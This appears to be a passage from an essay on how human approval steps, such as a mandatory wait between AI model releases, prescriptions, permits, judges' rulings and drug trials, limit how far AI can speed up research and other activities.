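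The wait would matter more as research got faster. Suppose a new model takes 180 days to develop and AI could cut that to 30, making development six times as fast. If development of the next model couldn't begin until a 90-day wait was over, each cycle would take 120 days, and development would be only 1.5 times as fast. In practice the wait would slow research less than this, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. The proposal is meant to slow this cycle, so the delay is an intended benefit here, although it is a drawback in prescribing or construction.

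Kapoor and Narayanan oppose government licensing of model releases. They argue that nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict more and more, including models that anyone can download. They would rather spend the effort on defences, such as finding and fixing vulnerable software in hospitals and power grids. This is a strong objection to permanent containment, but it has less force against a short wait meant only to buy time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

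### Activities with no authorized step, a cheap one or a scarce one

An authorized step is easy to get if many people can perform it in minutes or hours, and scarce if few people can or if it takes months. Most activities contain several steps, so the classification below uses the step most likely to delay a typical case.

| Activity | Main authorized step | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Software | None for most programs | No authorized step |
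| Mathematics | None | No authorized step |
| Prescribing | A licensed prescriber's approval | Cheap for a routine renewal |
| Construction | A permit and inspections | Cheap for a house extension |
| Litigation | A judge's decision | Scarce |
| Drug trials | Ethical and regulatory approval of tests on people | Scarce |

Software belongs in the first group because a company can shorten or drop code review without asking anyone. Programs that control cars on public roads or diagnose disease are exceptions.

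A mathematical proof needs nobody's approval to be valid, and AI's progress in mathematics has been correspondingly quick. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 50% on all but the hardest tier by March 2026. AI systems have since gone well beyond that. Journals and preprint servers can slow recognition of a proof by limiting what they accept.

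A routine renewal takes a prescriber a few minutes, so better preparation could let each prescriber handle many more. But a first prescription for a puzzling illness may require an examination and tests, and some patients wait weeks for an appointment.

The inspector's visits take up only a few hours of a house extension that lasts months. Most of that time goes on physical work, which AI that only gives advice does little to speed up. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect machines to take 7 to 15 years to master manual tasks in unpredictable surroundings, such as building sites. A large housing development, by contrast, can fall into the scarce group, because planning officials may take years over it and neighbours may sue.

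Most disputes never need a judge, but those that need a ruling depend on a small number of judges, and AI-assisted litigants are sending them more and more to read. Curl and his co-authors expect judges to respond by taking longer or delegating more to assistants. The shortage of judges is partly a political choice, since a legislature could appoint more of them or send more disputes to arbitration.

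Drug trials are the hardest to speed up with AI. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years: four to find and test a compound in the laboratory, seven for trials in people and one for the regulator's final review. An AI system that did the laboratory work instantly would save four years, making the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Trials are slow mainly because the law requires evidence from patients, who take time to get better or worse. Permission to begin is a smaller delay, since an American company can usually start its first trial 30 days after applying to the FDA, once an ethics board has agreed. AI might help by choosing more promising drugs or making trials smaller, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years.
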